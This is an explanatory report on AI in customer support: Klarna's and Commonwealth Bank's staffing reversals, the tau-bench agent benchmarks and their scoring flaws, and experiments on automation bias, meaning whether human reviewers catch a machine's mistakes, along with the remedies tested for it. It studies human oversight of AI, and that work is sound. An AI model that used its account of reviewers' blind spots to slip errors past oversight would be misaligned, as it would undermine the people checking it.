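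Klarna's return to hiring began as a pilot with two agents, who logged in from home in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber type of setup". Klarna described them as an "addition, not a rehire or reversal" in City AM's *Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*. It eventually wanted to replace its "few thousand" outsourced agents with people it recruited directly, many of them enthusiastic customers. By early 2026 Siemiatkowski was calling the scheme a success and saying that customers were very satisfied with the new agents.

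His remark about lower quality was therefore at least partly about cheap human support. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, quotes him as saying that outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates". In the same month he told Kantrowitz that the assistant's average satisfaction score equalled that of human agents. Both statements can be true if the human agents were not very good.

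Klarna kept the assistant throughout and gave it more to do. According to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025), Siemiatkowski said in November 2025 that he did not think hiring was right for the company at that point, and he expects its headcount to fall below 2,000 by 2030. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which the board signed in February 2026, describes the assistant as available around the clock in more than 25 markets. If the assistant cannot resolve a problem, customers can ask for a person or request a callback.

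Klarna's figures for 2026 are mostly financial. In February, the company reported that headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 and that revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reported a 27% rise in revenue from the year before and a profit of $9 million, compared with a loss of $53 million a year earlier. These figures don't show whether customer support is good, because a company can reach them with bad support, at least for a while. The latest figure for the assistant itself appears to be from November 2025, when Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 agents.

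Klarna's statements of May 2025 also allow a rough estimate of the assistant's share of the work. The assistant handled two thirds of chats, which Klarna equated with the work of 800 people, yet a few thousand human agents remained. If there were 3,000, the assistant was doing about a fifth of the work, and if there were 2,000, a little under 30%. "A few thousand" is vague, and some of those agents may have worked part-time, but most of the work was evidently in phone calls, complaints and the remaining third of chats.

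### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. A new AI voice bot on the bank's enquiries line was to replace 45 of them (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). According to the union, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*).

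Staff told the union that this was "an outright lie". They said calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime, and managers had told team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not disclose its call volumes.

The bank reversed the job cuts in August, before the tribunal had ruled. In a statement to Information Age, quoted in *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error*, it said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other work in the bank and leaving with a payment. The bank's statement does not mention calls, but Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* attributes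 the error to management not properly considering that the rise in calls would continue for months.

Both sides may have had their facts right. Suppose staff used to take 50,000 calls a week, and demand then grew to 54,000. If a bot answers 2,000 of those, staff still get 52,000, which is fewer than they would get without the bot but more than before. The 2,000 calls matter for deciding whether to keep the bot, but staffing has to depend on the 52,000 that remain.

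Even if demand had stayed flat, 2,000 calls a week look like too few to justify the cut. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes for each call the bot was supposed to have removed. Staff also spend time on breaks, training, notes and waiting, but even if they spent only half their hours on calls, each call would have to last over 25 minutes. Simple enquiries, which the bank said it was automating, are usually much shorter. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45 that it did not make public.

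The bank kept automating after the reversal. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote in May 2026 that smaller teams would do some work and that "pretending otherwise does not protect workers", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. By that month, the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a person. Reports emerged in July that hundreds of people who answered the bank's chats had lost their jobs, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. They worked for Nutun, an outsourcing company based in Johannesburg, so they were not on the bank's payroll, just as the 700 agents had not been on Klarna's.

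Once software handles 90% of requests, the number of staff needed depends heavily on its success rate. Out of a million conversations, 100,000 reach a person. If the rate falls to 80%, perhaps because the bank launches a product the chatbot has no information about, 200,000 reach a person and the remaining staff have twice as much work.

### What the usual measures leave out

Support managers often track "containment" and "deflection". Containment is the share of conversations that end without involving staff, including those where the customer gives up. Deflection is the share of requests that software keeps from reaching staff at all. CX Foundation warns that service gets worse when companies treat such measures as the goal.

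These measures also treat every request as equal, although companies automate the easy ones first. Siemiatkowski's example of a common question is whether a payment has gone through, which software can answer by looking it up. Suppose a call centre takes 1,000 calls a day, of which 700 are simple and last four minutes and 300 are complicated and last 15:

simple calls = 700 × 4 = 2,800 minutes

complicated calls = 300 × 15 = 4,500 minutes

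A bot that takes every simple call removes 70% of the calls but only 38% of the work. A manager who cuts staff by 70% will have about half the people needed. The average length of the calls staff answer also rises from 7.3 minutes to 15, so they may seem slower even though they are working at the same pace.

Average quality can mislead even more. In the next example, again with invented numbers, the software is worse than the staff at both kinds of request but has the higher overall score:

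| Who answers | Easy requests solved | Hard requests solved | All requests solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 644 of 700 (92%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 664 of 750 (89%) |
| Staff | 95 of 100 (95%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 215 of 250 (86%) |

The software scores higher only because most of its requests are easy. If the staff answered all 1,000 requests at the same success rates, they would solve 920. Staff and software together solve 879, so unsolved requests rise from 80 to 121.

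Klarna claims that its assistant matches human agents on satisfaction, but equal average scores don't show equal quality when the two handle different work. Siemiatkowski himself said that satisfaction depends on the type of task, with software often better at basic tasks and a skilled person usually better at complex ones. March adds that Klarna, as Siemiatkowski admitted, had weak help pages and phone menus before the assistant, so better help pages might have produced some of the same gain.

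The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence, since people whose problem is unsolved often come back. It misses those who give up, and may miss those who phone after a failed chat. Klarna also surveys customers after they contact first-line support, asking whether it resolved their problem and how satisfied they were. This measures resolution more directly, but only for customers who respond, and some may not yet know that support gave them wrong information. The consumer targets section of the annual report lists metrics for privacy and marketing complaints but not these two survey results, and Klarna had not yet set targets with deadlines for its effects on consumers.

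A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning customers with the same kind of question to software or a person, then checking a month later how many in each group still had the problem. It should also add up what the wrong answers cost, since a company can be liable for them, as Air Canada was.

### Tests of whether agents follow the rules

*τ-bench* (also written tau-bench), a 2024 paper by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the software company Sierra, measures one part of support quality directly, using tasks whose right outcome is known in advance. A language model plays the customer, following private instructions that set out the customer's identity and goals. The agent under test has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a simulated shop or airline. The policy might forbid changes to the cheapest class of ticket or require the customer's explicit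 consent before the agent alters an order.

After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. A polite agent that refunds the wrong item fails, even though the same conversation would count as a success in a containment figure.

Tau-bench also measures consistency. Its researchers run each task several times and calculate pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of *k* attempts:

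pass^*k* = the average, over all tasks, of (chance of success on that task)^*k*

If an agent has a 90% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of getting all eight right is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

That is the lowest possible score for an agent that averages 90%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it still scores 90% over eight attempts. Both agents make the same number of mistakes over many customers, but the second is much easier to manage because the company can find the kind of request it fails on and send those requests to a person. Any request might go wrong with the first agent, and one or two tests would probably not reveal the problem.

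Early results fell between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved about 2% on all eight, so many of its failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

Scores have since risen. *τ²-bench* (2025), by Barres and colleagues, added a telephone company whose customers must do some of the work themselves, such as changing a phone setting with the agent's guidance. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks when the test came out. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, along with 91.9% on the shop tasks. These are single-attempt averages. If the shop failures were random, the model would get all eight attempts at a task right about half the time.

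A harder successor, *τ-Knowledge*, appeared in March 2026. It simulates a bank whose rules are spread over about 700 documents, so the agent must find the relevant policy before applying it. The best models at the time solved only about a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt. Labs have since released several stronger models, so this result doesn't show how well current agents perform. But the gap between the two tests in early 2026 shows how much easier an agent's job is when it is given the right policy.

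Benchmark scores can also be too high. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the original airline tasks, because the correct outcome was often to refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. Simulated customers are more cooperative than many real ones, and a company's actual policy may be out of date or contradict itself.

### Evidence from workplaces and customers

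The best controlled evidence of benefit comes from software that helped support agents rather than replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who had it with similar agents who did not yet. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

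The tool was much weaker than today's models, so the study probably understates what current software could add. The study does not show what would have happened if the company had removed its human agents, because a person read each suggestion and could discard it. The experts, whom a company most needs for its hardest cases, gained least from the tool.

Customers report mixed results. In 2025 Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. Qualtrics did not compare them with customers who had asked a person for help with the same problems, and people who contact human support often get no help either.

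Employers' reports suggest that Commonwealth Bank's misjudgment was not unusual. In a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, reported in IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, 32% said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of gains from AI or automation, and then hired for the same role again. Of those who had rehired, 40% cited knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 38% cited a greater need for human oversight or quality control than they had expected. Robert Half has an interest in these results because it earns money when companies hire. A manager at a large company could answer yes if it had reversed a single cut, so the survey doesn't show what share of the lost jobs came back. It also covers all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show how often companies reverse cuts in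 customer support.

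## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Companies that have people oversee software assume those people will notice its mistakes, as do armed forces that have officers approve strikes and brokerages that have customers approve trades. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested this assumption by giving people a machine's advice, making some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow it. The results vary widely. In one experiment, army cadets gave up a correct answer in only about 8% of the rounds in which the machine was wrong. In another, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of their scans correctly when the software's advice was wrong.

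### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which predates these experiments, makes the best-known argument against relying on a human monitor. It concerns industrial plants where computers ran the process and operators watched. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who then have to take over when something has already gone wrong. This takes more skill than normal running, yet they have had little recent practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that.

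Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

More practice would help with these problems, but not with another that Bainbridge described. Companies often automate a decision because the computer makes it better than a person, and then give a person what she called "an impossible task", judging whether the computer decided correctly. If the person's judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear when they should override the computer.

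### Missed events and wrong instructions in a flight simulator

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when staff reportedly trusted Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's work, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong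 but the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid worked (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, although one look at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

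The aid still improved the overall score because it was usually right. When it worked, it raised the success rate by 12.7 percentage points. On the 12 occasions when it failed, success was about 51.6 points lower than without it. These figures give the failure rate at which the aid would have stopped being useful:

break-even failure rate = gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 12.7 ÷ (12.7 + 51.6) ≈ 20%

The aid failed 12% of the time. If it had failed more than about 20% of the time and the students had trusted it just as much, they would have done better without it. This calculation counts every event equally, but a single failure with serious consequences could outweigh many small gains.

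### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge each one from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

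People changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. It was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they find out more.

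These differences are modest, and changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. People had identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly in five practice rounds, hardly better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. But among those who did badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% with greater AI background. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped people choose when to follow it.

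Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI.

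The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that, because West Point selects its students and the public took the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar.

People can also reject a machine's good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes did this in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified as civilian. In the experiment, both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

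That comparison is doubtful because the 45% is not a reliable measure of how often people refused a correction they needed. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 519 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start, and so had no reason to switch, would then count as having rejected good advice.

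### Wrong advice from language models

People can question a language model, which might make its errors easier to find. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a model for up to five minutes each. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others.

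When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two models were about equally persuasive. They deliberately chose hard questions. People got only 47% right in a preliminary test with two options per question, so most had no independent way to tell a good argument from a bad one.

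In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 1,372 people attempted puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and could consult an AI assistant. Compared with people who had no assistant, they scored 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when they had made a mistake. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

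By the same break-even formula, people would do better without this assistant only if it were wrong more than 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the aid in the flight simulator. The students in the simulator could read the gauges almost perfectly by themselves, so bad advice made their performance much worse. The puzzles were difficult without help, so good advice could improve people's results more and bad advice could do less harm.

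Medical experts also miss a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

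In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue images for the share of tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one. They corrected a mistake of their own in 29, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 7% looks much better than the radiologists' results partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Recording their own judgment first may also have made the experts less willing to abandon it.

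### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A person who reviews a machine's decisions can remove errors and add new ones. For every 100 decisions:

errors removed = 100 × machine's error rate × share of errors caught

errors added = 100 × (1 − machine's error rate) × share of correct decisions overruled

Suppose a machine is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, which removes three errors per 100 decisions. If the reviewer also overrules 4% of the correct decisions, that adds 3.8 errors, and the machine would have done better alone. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, a reviewer who still catches 60% of its errors helps only if they overrule fewer than about 0.6% of its correct decisions.

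However, the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Refusing to strike a real military target usually does far less harm than approving a strike on a school, so a reviewer who refuses too often may still be worth having.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Access to the model made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access had apparently failed to use much of what the model could offer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement when doctors had GPT-4.

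Advice from a machine tends to help less knowledgeable people most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. This complicates human review, because the people who gain most from the advice are often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

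Checking can also take more effort than it saves. Bainbridge mentions a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they made every decision themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

In another flight simulator experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. It also did not help to show the word "Verify" beside each instruction or to tell students that they must verify every one. Explaining automation bias to them in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

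The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague with no other task might have been more useful. But Bainbridge wrote that someone whose only job is to watch can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little happens.

Holding people responsible has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, told some professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

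Experiments summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on bad advice if they have to commit to an answer before seeing it. Someone who has already written down a different answer at least knows there is a disagreement. But the reviewer has to do the whole task, which removes much of the time saved by automation. This approach also works only if the reviewer has separate evidence, which the officers who reviewed the Minab target apparently lacked.

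In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still in testing. Comparable members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The descriptions applied to the adviser in general and did not identify which answers were wrong.

General warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had little or no effect in the experiments reviewed by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. More specific cues worked better, such as describing the kinds of case in which a system tends to fail or marking the uncertain parts of an answer. But a confidence score can help only if it is lower when the system is wrong, and software that relies on a false record may give a wrong answer a very high score.

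**Making answers easier to check.** Blanchard and colleagues also found that people followed fewer wrong answers when they cited sources. Explanations without sources could make people accept more wrong answers, probably because an explanation makes an answer seem complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. A screen that lets someone approve a proposal with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would probably have the same effect.

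Jones and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. Many never do, especially if nobody investigates the decisions they approve. An organisation could provide this feedback by planting errors among a reviewer's cases, because it would already know the right answers.

Few experiments have tested planted errors directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, so occasional machine errors may keep people alert. However, Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a machine if a company deliberately makes it fail more often. Telling reviewers about each planted error immediately afterwards might limit this loss of trust.

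Planting errors would also test how well human review works. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, and these are as hard to spot as real ones, the share of real errors they catch is probably between 50% and 70%.

Time pressure makes people's errors worse, but they also accept wrong advice without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts accepted wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, though their errors were larger when they had to hurry. Shaw and Nave gave half of 485 people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy, but people relied heavily on the assistant either way, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback, which improved scores, but faulty advice still lowered them.

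More time therefore helps only if the reviewer has something to check and uses the time to check it. An Israeli officer described 20-second reviews, which are too short for that, though Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such short reviews were probably wrong.

### From experiments to trained operators

Many of these experiments used students or paid online participants who lost nothing by being wrong, so they probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found the bias with studies that did not. In seven of them, experts did tasks similar to their real work. Three found much weaker evidence of bias than the other studies did, and four found none.

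The radiologists are a clear exception, since they were experts doing a familiar task and the wrong suggestions still misled them. Ten correct suggestions in a row may have persuaded them that the system was reliable. People come to trust real software in the same way, but over months or years.

Laboratory studies may also underestimate the problem, because their machines fail often. The radiologists' system was wrong in 30% of the later cases and the flight-simulator aid in 12%. An operator whose software fails once in 10,000 cases could work for weeks without seeing an error. By Bainbridge's argument, that operator would find it much harder to stay alert, and an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot reproduce those conditions.

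The cadets are the closest of these groups to real users of targeting software, but they were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. The survey also did not test errors of omission, which Skitka's training failed to reduce.

There is even less evidence from finance and customer support. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of how real customers respond to false answers from a company's chatbot. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents and measured how many problems the agents solved with AI suggestions, but not how often they caught a bad suggestion.

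Experiments on individuals also leave out the orders people work under. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decision, not from automation bias. Training can have the same effect, as it did for the Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had taught to trust the system.
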